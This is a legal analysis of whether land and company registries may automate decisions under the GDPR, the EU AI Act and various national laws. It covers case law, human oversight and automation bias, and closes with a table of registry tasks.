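Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, which holds even if nobody invokes it. For the prohibition to apply, there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or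 similarly significant effect.

If software refuses to register a house buyer and no person looks at the file, all three conditions appear to be met, because the buyer does not become the owner. Registering the buyer automatically also has legal effects, since the seller loses the house. If a fraudster has impersonated the seller, the real owner may lose it without knowing about the decision.

Article 22 may apply even to automated matching of names and plot numbers. It covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that other processing counts as well. Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble could support a narrower reading, because it describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects", such as someone's reliability or economic situation. The CJEU did not have to choose between these readings in *SCHUFA*, because credit scoring is clearly profiling. A registry would be unwise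 to rely on the narrower one.

A fully automated decision is allowed as an exception if it is necessary for a contract between the person and the body that controls the data, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A house buyer normally has no contract with the registry. Consent is also a weak basis, because a German buyer cannot become the owner without the registry and so has little real choice. The buyer also cannot consent for the seller. In practice, a registry therefore needs a law that authorises the decision.

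That law must contain suitable safeguards for the people affected. Drawing on recital 71, the CJEU held that these safeguards must include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, measures to minimise and correct errors, data security, and protection against discrimination. People must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. The processing must also comply with the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy, and with extra restrictions on sensitive data. National legislatures have written very different laws under this exception.

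The rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision help an applicant who has received a refusal, but they are of little use to an heir who does not know that the registry has registered somebody else. A law on automatic register entries would therefore need some way to warn the recorded owner or other affected people, preferably before the entry takes effect.

Companies have no rights under Article 22, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. If one company sells a warehouse to another and software refuses the entry, neither company is entitled to a human decision under the GDPR, even if the refusal costs millions. If software deletes a director from the company register, the director is probably protected, because the deletion concerns an identifiable person and may affect their ability to act for the company. A mortgage application can involve both a homeowner, who has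 rights under Article 22, and a bank, which does not.

### When staff nearly always follow the recommendation

Most registries that adopt AI will probably keep a registrar in the procedure and assume that Article 22 does not apply, but *SCHUFA* makes this assumption less safe.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked the company for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but would not disclose which details it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

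The Wiesbaden court that heard her case had found that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The CJEU held that when a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by saying that it only prepared a decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

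Suppose a registry's software recommends 1,000 refusals in a year, and the registrars follow 990 of them. The registry could distinguish this from *SCHUFA* because the Court's argument about a gap in protection concerned a scorer, a bank and a customer. In the registry, one public body runs the software and makes the decision, so an applicant knows whom to ask for an explanation. The registrar also has a legal duty to examine the application, whereas a bank is largely free to lend or refuse.

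Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment more broadly. In their view, the test is whether the final decision rests decisively on the automated one, even if the responsible person has full power to decide otherwise. They conclude that providers and deployers can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still produce an automated decision under Article 22. Similarly, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, human intervention must involve real reflection.

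When a registry produces its own recommendations, it seems simplest to ask whether the registrar considered the file at all. If not, the refusal is based solely on automated processing, and the reasoning in *SCHUFA* is not needed to show this. The judgment is more directly relevant when a separate organisation supplies the recommendation. For example, a registry might buy fraud scores from a company that keeps its method secret, and then refuse nearly every application with a high score.

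A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that registrars are careless. If 20 of the 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong, registrars who catch every error and make none of their own will still follow 980, or 98%, while registrars who accept every recommendation will follow 100%. If registrars follow 990, at least ten wrong refusals got through, but the registry can tell this only if somebody knows that 20 were wrong. A registry that wants to defend its procedure therefore needs to know how its registrars handle the software's mistakes.

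If Article 22 applies and no law authorises the procedure, the registry may not use it. The GDPR has no rule on whether an existing register entry then remains valid, so national law presumably decides this. The CJEU may say more about where Article 22 applies. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, reported a new case from Austria between a consumer group and an online retailer that used automated risk scores.

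### What an applicant can ask to have explained

People subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should get, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor.

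According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller (here the scoring company) must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. According to another commentary on Mondaq, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the duty either, because neither is concise and intelligible.

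Suppose a program refuses to register a house sale because the seller's surname has changed since she bought the house. Telling her that "the data did not match" would probably not be enough. The registry would have to identify the two names that the program compared, and could add that a marriage certificate would have led to a different result. Such an explanation can be difficult to produce for a machine-learning system. The registry cannot have a language model write a plausible reason afterwards, because the explanation must describe what the system actually did.

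If the software's supplier objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, the controller has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law may not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets, as Austrian law did. A registry should therefore make sure, before it buys a system, that the contract lets it obtain and pass on this information.

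These GDPR rights to an explanation do not cover a refusal that a registrar really decided with the help of software, but the AI Act's right to an explanation may. Under the Act's *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The text refers to an "affected person" without adding "natural", so a company can at least argue that it is covered.

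Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it covers only high-risk systems. A commentary published by AlgoSoc suggests that these limits may reduce its practical effect. The article might still matter for registries, where drafts approved by a registrar are likely to be more common than fully automatic refusals.

The GDPR's access rules may also change. Arthur Cox, a law firm, describes a proposed amendment that would let controllers charge a fee or refuse a request if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the requester is abusing their rights for purposes other than data protection. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities suggested that lawmakers reconsider this lower burden of proof. Depending on its final wording, the amendment could affect an owner who requests an explanation to win a property dispute.

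### Conditions for effective oversight

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, examines what oversight requires in practice. The paper does not interpret the law or bind national registries, but it is useful because the AI Act leaves many practical details open.

The paper adopts four conditions from earlier research. Overseers need a means to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act has fairly clear counterparts to the first three. It covers intentions less fully, and these depend partly on the employer. A conscientious registrar may still approve doubtful drafts if the registry rewards staff only for clearing the backlog.

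Formal authority to override a program can fail in practice, as it did in Poland's employment offices. From 2014 to 2019 they used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A registry could easily have the same problem if it made staff justify every departure from the software to head office.

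The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to arrange oversight accordingly. It also suggests showing trainees examples of the system's failures. Where time permits, overseers can record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation. In a registry, this would mean hiding the draft until the registrar has chosen between an entry, an interim order and a refusal. Doing so would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so a registry might do it only for a sample of cases or for the difficult ones.

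A second registrar could also check important decisions. They can review the first registrar's decision, or both can decide without knowing the other's view. Deciding separately prevents the first decision from influencing the second, although both registrars may still be influenced if they see the same software draft.

The EDPS also warns organisations against using the overseer as a scapegoat. This is a particular danger where registrars are personally liable by law, as in Spain. A registrar with 72 seconds per file may be legally responsible for an error that the provider's design and the registry's quota made likely. The EDPS recommends investigating the whole arrangement after a failure, and does not accept human oversight as a reason to use an unreliable system.

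### Awareness of bias and tests of oversight

The AI Act's treatment of automation bias looks weak by comparison. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to issue a notice. A registrar could dismiss a warning about over-reliance every morning and still approve two hundred drafts without checking them carefully.

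Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where workload, training and accountability all contribute to it. A software company can improve the screen but cannot give a registrar more time. They argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes, because Article 26 requires competent and supported overseers. This is plausible, but the Act does not say so expressly.

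Another gap is that the rule on automation bias does not apply to systems that avoid high-risk status because their work is narrow or preparatory, even though people may rely too much on a tool that only supports a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider this risk when they claim the exemption.

The wording is cautious for several reasons. Researchers do not fully understand what causes automation bias or how to reduce it in each setting, and people can also distrust software too much. If a provider filled the screen with warnings, registrars might start rejecting correct drafts, which would delay sales and cost applicants money. A law that fixed particular remedies for every high-risk system could soon be out of date.

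Laux and Ruschemeier propose putting the detail into harmonised standards, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. A standard could refer to the current state of research and require measures that reduce the bias. They see testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but expect little support for requiring it everywhere because of the cost. They argue that even the present text requires more than a notice, since Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively.

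This would be difficult to enforce after the fact. One wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, since a registrar could have made the same mistake without software. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that psychologists could examine the working conditions and the time stamps. Two hundred approvals a few seconds apart would be fairly strong evidence. People may also disagree about the right answer to a legal question. Nobody could fault a registrar for following the software on the disputed usufruct question merely because another court decided differently. A clear error, such as a mortgage amount with a missing zero, is a much better test case.

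Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check compliance in advance. In one, an auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. This takes few resources, but a registry could pass even if its registrars never caught an error.

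Alternatively, overseers can work with the system for a set time while someone measures whether they detect faulty outputs and correctly override them. A registry could mix 20 files with known errors into 200 ordinary ones. It would have to use a copy of the register or block the test files from becoming entries, because otherwise a missed error could end up in someone's title.

If a registrar caught 12 of the 20 errors, the measured detection rate would be 60%. With so few test files, the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. Testing several registrars would give a better estimate, and the registry could then compare different screens or time limits. The registry should also count correct drafts that registrars reject, or a registrar who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

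Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such studies need expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that it is unclear how often the studies should be repeated. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the checklist's results are not clear enough. Registries might reasonably test the drafting of entries and refusals and use checklists for clerical tools.

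Whether providers will have to do any of this depends largely on unfinished standards. Langer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that European and international standards on oversight were still being developed, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, no harmonised standard on oversight had appeared by October 2026. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14. Registries elsewhere can consult it, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would.

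## National laws and court rulings on decisions made without an official

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a registry normally needs a law that allows it to let software decide alone. The AI Act is not such a law. Mir (2024), in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, points out that the Act does not directly settle whether automating a decision requires a legal basis, whether software may exercise discretion, how an authority can give reasons for the output of an opaque system, or when a person must review the result.

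Mir explains this by the Act's roots in product safety law. Like EU law on lifts or toys, the Act treats an AI system as a product that may be dangerous but that companies should be able to sell across the EU under one set of rules. Mir doubts that the EU could have gone much further for national authorities, but still judges the Act favourably overall, partly because it covers high-risk systems that materially influence a decision even if an official signs it. National rules on automation usually apply only if no official takes part.

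Member states may not impose extra requirements on sellers of ordinary AI systems, but according to Mir they may set stricter rules for their own authorities. They could forbid the full automation of certain decisions, or prohibit machine learning where a statute already sets the criteria. The restriction on machine learning would particularly affect registries, since statutes set most of the conditions for an entry.

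### Germany and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion if it may choose between several lawful outcomes, as when it decides whether to make an owner tear down an illegal shed. It has a margin of judgement if the courts largely accept its assessment of a vague legal term, as they do with some exam grades.

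Section 35a has applied since 1 January 2017, according to the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling, but it does not authorise any particular decision. Public broadcasters, for example, issue licence fee notices automatically under a separate provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*. Most of these notices require little judgement because the fee is a flat amount per home.

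Software may also miss a fact that no field on the form covers. Section 24 of the Act therefore requires authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts that a party reports and the automatic procedure would miss. A bill in the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, copied this duty and section 35a into state law. German tax law goes further by letting taxpayers use a free-text field to have an official look at their return and by requiring tax offices to have officials examine a random sample of returns. A registry with a similar field could learn from a notary's note that the seller had just revoked a power of attorney.

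The conditions in section 35a would exclude fewer registry decisions than one might expect. A registrar who finds that an application meets every legal condition has no discretion to refuse the entry. Even the usufruct question on which German appeal courts disagree has only one correct answer in law, so a statute could let software decide it without departing from the principle behind section 35a. The choice between a refusal and an interim order would be a better candidate for exclusion, because it arguably leaves the registrar some discretion.

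The test in Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, suits registries better. Software may decide a matter if the authority has determined in advance that nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people wrote beforehand, which excludes systems that learn their own rules. A registrar could therefore judge whether a power of attorney covers a house sale and leave the rest to software, but the software could not resolve the usufruct question.

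A Finnish authority must also document the rules and adopt a formal decision to deploy the system, and that decision must identify who is responsible for the system. The constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, and lawmakers wanted this to stay true when no official handles the individual case.

In Finland, people affected by an automated decision must be able to demand a free review, which a person must decide. The exception is for decisions that grant a request and concern no other party. Registering a change to a company's postal address would probably be exempt, but registering a house sale would not, because it also concerns the seller, who loses ownership.

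Germany has been revising its Act for other purposes. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a bill to reduce bureaucracy, proposed no change to section 35a when the government introduced it in January. According to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), parliament passed the bill by June with added rules on electronic documents. The government planned to submit another bill to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. It would make deemed approval, where an applicant has a permit if the authority fails to decide in time, the rule instead of the exception.

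A deemed permit is also a decision made without an official, and it needs no software. It could complicate a registrar's work. If the Berlin owner who wanted to divide a building had relied on a deemed permit, the registrar would have needed to know whether the district office had missed its deadline. The Act already lets applicants demand a written certificate that a deemed approval has taken effect, which would help.

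The German government still wants a person to decide in areas that call for more judgement. Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bundeskabinett* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the cabinet backed AI support for processing asylum applications but left the final decision to a person.

### Broader permissions

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act allows decisions to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. Authorities need no further law to automate a decision, and the section does not exclude discretionary cases or machine-learning systems. The authority remains responsible for the decision and generally has to give reasons when it significantly affects someone. The authority must also correct some obvious errors itself, and the person affected can usually appeal to a court.

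It is doubtful whether such a general rule contains the safeguards that the GDPR requires. For example, Section 28 does not give anyone a right to be heard by a person before the decision takes effect. The Act's ordinary rules on hearings and appeals may provide some of the missing safeguards, but mostly for people who are parties to the case.

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 also applies to automated administrative acts in general and mainly concerns who is responsible for them. Before automating an act, an administration must designate the body in charge of specifying, programming, maintaining and supervising the system and, where appropriate, auditing its source code. It must also name the body against which people can bring a challenge. The article does not limit automation to decisions that involve no discretion.

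A right to challenge a decision may be of limited use if nobody outside the administration can examine the program used to make it. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio, a transparency organisation, was entitled to the source code of BOSCO, the program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The government had refused to release it, citing security and intellectual property. A registry that buys software from a private supplier could face a similar request.

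Section 18(3) of Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act required a human to approve every decision, according to notes published by Parlament Österreich. On 23 September 2026, the lower house voted to add a section 18a, which lets authorities issue written decisions fully automatically, using either rules or AI. The three governing parties voted for it and the Freedom Party and the Greens voted against it, according to Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026). The second chamber still had to agree, which observers regarded as a formality.

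The state secretary for digitalisation gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples of what authorities could automate. But the government's impact assessment, the Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026), did not specify which matters authorities would automate, so it could not estimate the savings. The new section will not allow software to record a house sale in the land register, because the Act governs administrative authorities and Austrian courts keep the land and company registers.

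The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D define a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. Such a decision no longer needs a specific authorising law, a contract or explicit consent, unless it relies on sensitive data, such as health data. The organisation must instead tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

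If a registry relies on quick approvals and its clerks have barely a minute for each refusal, their review may not count as "meaningful", and applicants may be entitled to these safeguards.

Data protection law does not settle whether a British authority has the power to leave a decision to a computer. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make social security decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. Section 100 of the Land Registration Act 2002 lets any authorised member of HM Land Registry carry out the registrar's functions, but it does not mention computers. One could argue that software carries out what authorised staff decided when they approved its rules. This argument is more convincing for a fixed checklist than for a machine-learning system, whose behaviour staff did not specify.

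### French and Italian rulings

French law allows fully automated decisions about individuals in public administration, but requires the authority to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it. The authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. It must also state in the decision that it used an algorithm, or the decision is void. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, and an authority may not decide an administrative appeal by algorithm alone.

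The Constitutional Council upheld these rules in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, but held that they impose two limits. An authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm if a legally protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

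The first limit does not necessarily exclude all machine learning. If a registry trained a model on past applications, tested it, and then froze it, the model would no longer revise its own rules, so the registry could argue that it had validated them. The duty to explain each decision in detail would probably be the bigger obstacle.

The ban on automated appeals also fills a gap in EU law. As Mir notes, the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to list systems that resolve administrative appeals as high-risk, but the final text omits them. The Act's oversight rules might therefore not apply when an agency that keeps a register uses AI to answer complaints. In France and Finland, national law still requires a person to consider the complaint.

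In Italy, judges had to develop the rules largely on their own. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly recruited teachers to schools, and some received posts far from home despite ranking well and stating other preferences. In judgment 2270/2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted automation as well suited to large numbers of standard cases, but treated the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form. Officials therefore had to settle any discretionary questions in advance, and judges had to be able to examine how the program reached its results.

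The court went further in judgment 8472/2019 of December 2019. It saw no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions, but it required that people be able to know how the algorithm works, that a human be able to check, validate or reject the result, and that the algorithm not discriminate. The body with the legal power to decide remains responsible. The court did not require a specific statute authorising automation, because it regarded the algorithm as a way of organising the procedure.

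It is less clear what the human must contribute, and whether a registrar who sees only a weekly report would meet that requirement. Italy has since adopted a stricter rule for AI. Under Article 14 of Law 132/2025, public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for those decisions.

### Who answers for a software error

In 2026, New Zealand's Court of Appeal considered whether people can challenge a public record in court if a computer produced it and no official made a choice. The case concerned criminal records, but the document in dispute resembled a register extract because software had compiled it on request from data in an underlying system.

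In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), a case in the Court of Appeal of New Zealand, a man had asked the Ministry of Justice for a report of his convictions. The report gave the date of each sentence as the date of the conviction too, although he had been convicted earlier. The courts' case management system had stored the right conviction date at first, but reports produced after sentencing no longer showed it. The ministry described the fault as complex and technical. It did not repair the software straight away, but sent him a report without the conviction date column and promised to tailor any future reports.

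The lower court had refused to review the matter because it considered filling in the report "essentially mechanical" and therefore saw no decision or exercise of public power to review. Under this reasoning, an authority that automated its work would have faced less judicial review, because its officials would have made fewer decisions for a court to examine.

The Court of Appeal disagreed. The ministry had adopted the system and operated it, and the police and judges relied on its data every day, including for sentencing. Producing the reports was therefore an exercise of government power and had to be open to review. The court thought the ministry had "ultimate responsibility for its accuracy". It left open how far a court should go in reviewing a mechanical process.

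The court dismissed the appeal because the errors had already been corrected and there was nothing left to order, so these remarks do not bind later courts. The judgment never mentions AI, but the law firm Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* presents it as notice to agencies that courts can review automated and AI-driven decisions. This inference is reasonable because the court's argument depends on who runs the system and who relies on it, not on how the software works.

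For a registry, this would mean it could not blame a supplier or the lack of a human decision when its software prints a wrong extract. Suppose an extract omits a €200,000 mortgage that the register itself shows. In Germany, public faith protects reliance on the register but not on the extract, so a buyer who trusted the extract would take the house with the mortgage and have to seek compensation. The buyer would have very little recourse if a court refused to consider the extract because a machine had produced it.

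The case also shows how hard it can be to get a record corrected. The man had approached a court registry officer and the Privacy Commissioner without success, and the record was corrected only after he sued. New Zealand's rules for the permanent court record include a safeguard that registries could copy. A judicial officer or registrar may correct a wrong entry, but the original must stay on the record so that anyone can later see what it contained.

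Several New Zealand statutes expressly allow "automated electronic systems" to make decisions, according to Simpson Grierson's *AI in government decision making*. Where a statute gives the power to a particular official and that official relies heavily on AI, it may be unclear who is really deciding. The same doubt arises in a registry whose legislation names the registrar as the decision-maker.

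### Replacing the German court officer

Section 35a does not apply to entries in the German land register, because the courts make them under their own procedural law. That law is written throughout for a human decision-maker. The Act on Court Officers assigns land register cases to the *Rechtspfleger*, a court officer who is independent and subject only to the law under section 9. Under the Land Register Ordinance, an entry in the electronic register should be possible only if the person responsible adds their surname and signs the entry electronically.

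Section 127 of the Land Register Code makes a small exception for data from the cadastre. State governments may allow the automatic transfer of new plot numbers into the register if the plot's boundaries have not changed. The legislature evidently considered this safe because a new number changes neither the owner nor the plot. If software transferred a changed boundary, it might move a strip of land from one owner to another.

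Parliament could amend these statutes, but it is less clear whether the constitution would let it remove the court officer altogether. In a paper on AI in the justice system, the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) list several provisions that may limit the use of AI. Article 92 of the constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, Article 97 protects their independence, and Article 19(4) guarantees effective legal protection against public authority.

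Article 92 probably does not protect the court officer's role. In a decision of 18 January 2000, the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished the *Rechtspfleger* from a judge in the constitutional sense. Most registration also does not settle a dispute, which is why the EU's Court of Justice does not regard it as a judicial function. If the constitution does not require a judge to make an ordinary mortgage entry, it is hard to see how Article 92 could require a human court officer to make it.

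Article 19(4) is a more serious obstacle. In the same case, a court officer had approved a transaction on behalf of the heirs to an estate, and procedural law then prevented the heirs from ever bringing the approval before a judge. The court held this unconstitutional because people must be able to have a judge review a court officer's decision that affects their rights, and the legislature may not prevent this by making the decision final at once.

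Land register entries already come close to this problem. Under section 71 of the Land Register Code, nobody can appeal against an entry as such, because others may already have relied on it. An owner can only ask for an objection to be entered, or for a deletion where the law allows one, and either may come too late. At present, a trained and independent officer examines the application first. If parliament replaced that officer with software, it would presumably have to protect owners in some other way before the entry is made, such as by giving them a warning and enough time to go to a judge.

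The Act on Court Officers reserves the first registration of a limited company for a judge, although states may transfer this task to court officers, and some have. This shows that legislation largely determines the level of the person who decides, but it does not show that no person is needed.

Section 9 protects the court officer's independence even from simple if-then software, which the court presidents say the AI Act does not cover. If a justice ministry installed a checklist that blocked every entry with a mismatched name, and the officer could not override it, the ministry would in effect be deciding those cases.

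### The Spanish registrar's responsibility

Spanish law ties a land registration decision to one named person more closely than Article 41 does for ordinary administrative decisions. Under Article 18 of the Mortgage Law, registrars use the submitted documents and existing entries to examine, "under their responsibility", whether the documents have the proper legal form, the parties have legal capacity, and the transaction is valid. The Commercial Code has a similar rule for company registers.

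Because the registrar's examination is limited to documents and entries, software could be given most of the relevant information. A registrar could use a program to extract the text of a deed and list possible defects. Under current law, however, a registrar who signs the program's conclusion without reading the deed remains liable for any resulting damage. Article 41 lets an administration designate a body responsible for its automated acts, but a registrar cannot transfer personal responsibility to an IT department in this way.

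Personal liability gives the registrar a strong reason to check applications, but also a reason to refuse doubtful ones, since a refusal seldom causes a third party to lose a house. Spanish law partly remedies this. An applicant who is refused can ask another registrar from an official list to re-examine the documents, and can also appeal, but nobody automatically re-examines an entry that the first registrar made.

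Registrars normally have 15 days to decide. If they miss the deadline, they lose 30% of their fee and the applicant can turn to a substitute, but the application is not approved by default. The penalty puts pressure on registrars to work faster, and so perhaps to rely more on software.

### The legality check for companies

Directive (EU) 2025/25 requires an administrative, judicial or notarial control before registration. This control must at least check that the founding documents meet the formal requirements, contain what the law prescribes, and have no obvious substantive legal defects.

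Software can do the first two checks fairly well, particularly if the founders used an official template. The third is harder. If three founders write their own rule that one of them can never be outvoted, somebody has to know whether national law permits it for that type of company. Limiting the check to obvious defects reduces the work, but a program still has to recognise an unusual clause before it can refer the clause to a person.

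The directive does not expressly require a human to carry out the control. A state that chose administrative control could argue that an authority's software provides it. That argument would be harder to make for judicial or notarial control, since both terms normally refer to a person who holds an office. If the software refused to register a company, the state would also have to consider Article 22 of the GDPR, at least where the refusal significantly affected the founder as an individual.

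Time limits may put more pressure on human examination than the directive's wording does. EU rules on forming companies online generally give authorities five working days if individuals use a template, and ten otherwise. In its 2026 plan for EU Inc., an optional EU-wide company form, the European Commission aims for registration within 48 hours.

Suppose a register court receives 120 applications on a Monday morning and its staff can examine 50 a day. They would finish on Wednesday, well within the five-day limit, but the last 20 applications would miss a 48-hour deadline. The court could hire more people for such peaks. It could also use software to compare each application with the template and have staff examine only the differences, which would save a lot of time if most founders left the template unchanged.

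A perfect template does not show whether the founder is using a stolen identity. EU law currently lets authorities require an applicant to appear in person, case by case, if they have reason to suspect identity fraud. Such an appointment would be difficult to arrange within 48 hours, so a deadline that short would need an exception that suspends it. A rule that registered the company automatically when the deadline passed would be much riskier, because a fraudulent application could succeed if the registry was too busy to check it in time.

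## Legal reasoning on which registry tasks can be automated

Most national laws allow or restrict automated decisions depending on whether the authority has discretion. For a register, this test does not account for people who never applied for anything, such as an owner whose signature somebody has forged. Such an owner could lose a house if the registrar approves the transfer, even when the registrar has no discretion over it.

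### Five tests

No statute contains the five tests below. They follow from the purpose of registers, which is legal certainty.

Whether a registry task can be automated depends on whether the facts and the rule fix the outcome. "The owner must consent to a mortgage" is a fixed rule, and a program can easily check that the file contains a consent, but whether the owner really gave it is a fact outside the file. According to the University of Tartu's *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), a law faculty's critical opinion on an Estonian bill, Estonia's justice ministry argues that software can even exercise discretion if people first turn the relevant considerations into rules. The ministry's example is late-payment interest on tax, where the length of the delay and the taxpayer's history may be enough to decide the case. This approach works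 as long as the officials who write the rules have thought of everything that matters.

Whether a registry task can be automated depends partly on whether its output itself changes a right or its priority. An entry does, but a list of missing documents does not. Even a time stamp can affect priority, and so decide which of two banks gets its money back.

Automation can remove the person who would have noticed an error before an outsider relied on it. Szajlai (2025), in *A közjegyzői okiraton alapuló ingatlan-nyilvántartási bejegyzés joghatása és a téves bejegyzések orvoslása*, describes Hungary's new land registration law, under which the automatic procedure covers the application form, powers of attorney and consents, but not the deed behind them. Szajlai thinks the authority is very unlikely to discover even an obvious error by itself, so the notary and the parties have to find it.

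A mistaken registry entry can be hard to reverse. Suppose a Hungarian notary types "gift" into the form although the deed says "sale", and notices a week after the entry. The entry can be corrected only if everyone affected applies jointly within three years of the decision and anyone who has since acquired a right agrees. Otherwise the matter goes to a civil court. Szajlai suggests that notaries obtain their clients' authority in advance to request corrections.

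Whether a registry task can be automated depends partly on whether someone can give reasons for the result and whether the people affected can challenge it. Some registries only make the entry and issue no separate decision. Filagova (2026), comparing practice across countries, regards a formal decision as an expression of legal certainty because the parties can use it to prove ownership. Finland's law on automated decisions (*Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta*, Finlex, 2023) requires the authority to state in the decision that it decided the matter automatically. Challenging an entry is harder, and in a Munich case (Gesetze Bayern, 2022) the owner's appeal achieved only an objection.

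Registrars sometimes fail these tests too, so it would be unfair to expect software to pass them every time. In *Australasian Torrens Automation, its Integrity and the Three Proof Requirements*, Thomas, Low and Griggs propose a more useful standard for title registers in Australia and New Zealand: a new system should be at least as safe as the manual one it replaces.

### The tests applied to registry tasks

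The table assumes a title register with public faith and a procedure like Germany's, where the order in which applications arrive matters. Signature checks and authority checks have separate rows because the answers about automating them differ.

| Task | Outcome fixed? | Changes a right or its rank? | Error seen in time? | Reversible, and who loses? | Reasons and challenge | Reasonable arrangement |
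|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time stamping | Yes | Yes, it can decide rank | Rarely, without a receipt | Hard after a rival's entry; the overtaken creditor loses | A log can prove the time | Automate, with receipts and a second log |
| Sorting | Usually | Only through a wrong queue | Usually, by staff | Yes, before entry | Little need | Automate and check samples |
| Completeness check | Yes, for whether a document is there | No, if the application still counts as received | Yes, by the applicant | Yes; the applicant loses time | The notice lists what is missing | Automate the notice, but accept the application |
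| Data extraction | Mostly | Only if the data goes straight into the register | Only if someone compares it with the deed | Yes, before entry | The deed settles most disputes | Automate; a person confirms names, plots and sums |
| Signature check | Yes, for the electronic certificate | No, but the entry depends on it | Not if someone else used the owner's card | Yes, before entry; later the owner may lose | A technical report | Automate the technical part |
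| Authority check | In simple cases | No, but the entry depends on it | Rarely | Yes, before entry; later the person represented may lose | Often needs legal reasons | Software flags problems; a person decides |
| Comparison with the register | Yes, for exact matches | No | A false mismatch, yes; a false match, rarely | Yes, before entry | The registry can show both values | Automate; a person resolves mismatches |
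| Fraud alert | No | No, but it can delay an entry | A false alarm, yes; a missed fraud, no | A false alarm costs time; a missed fraud can cost a house | Hard with a learned score | Use only to prompt a closer look |
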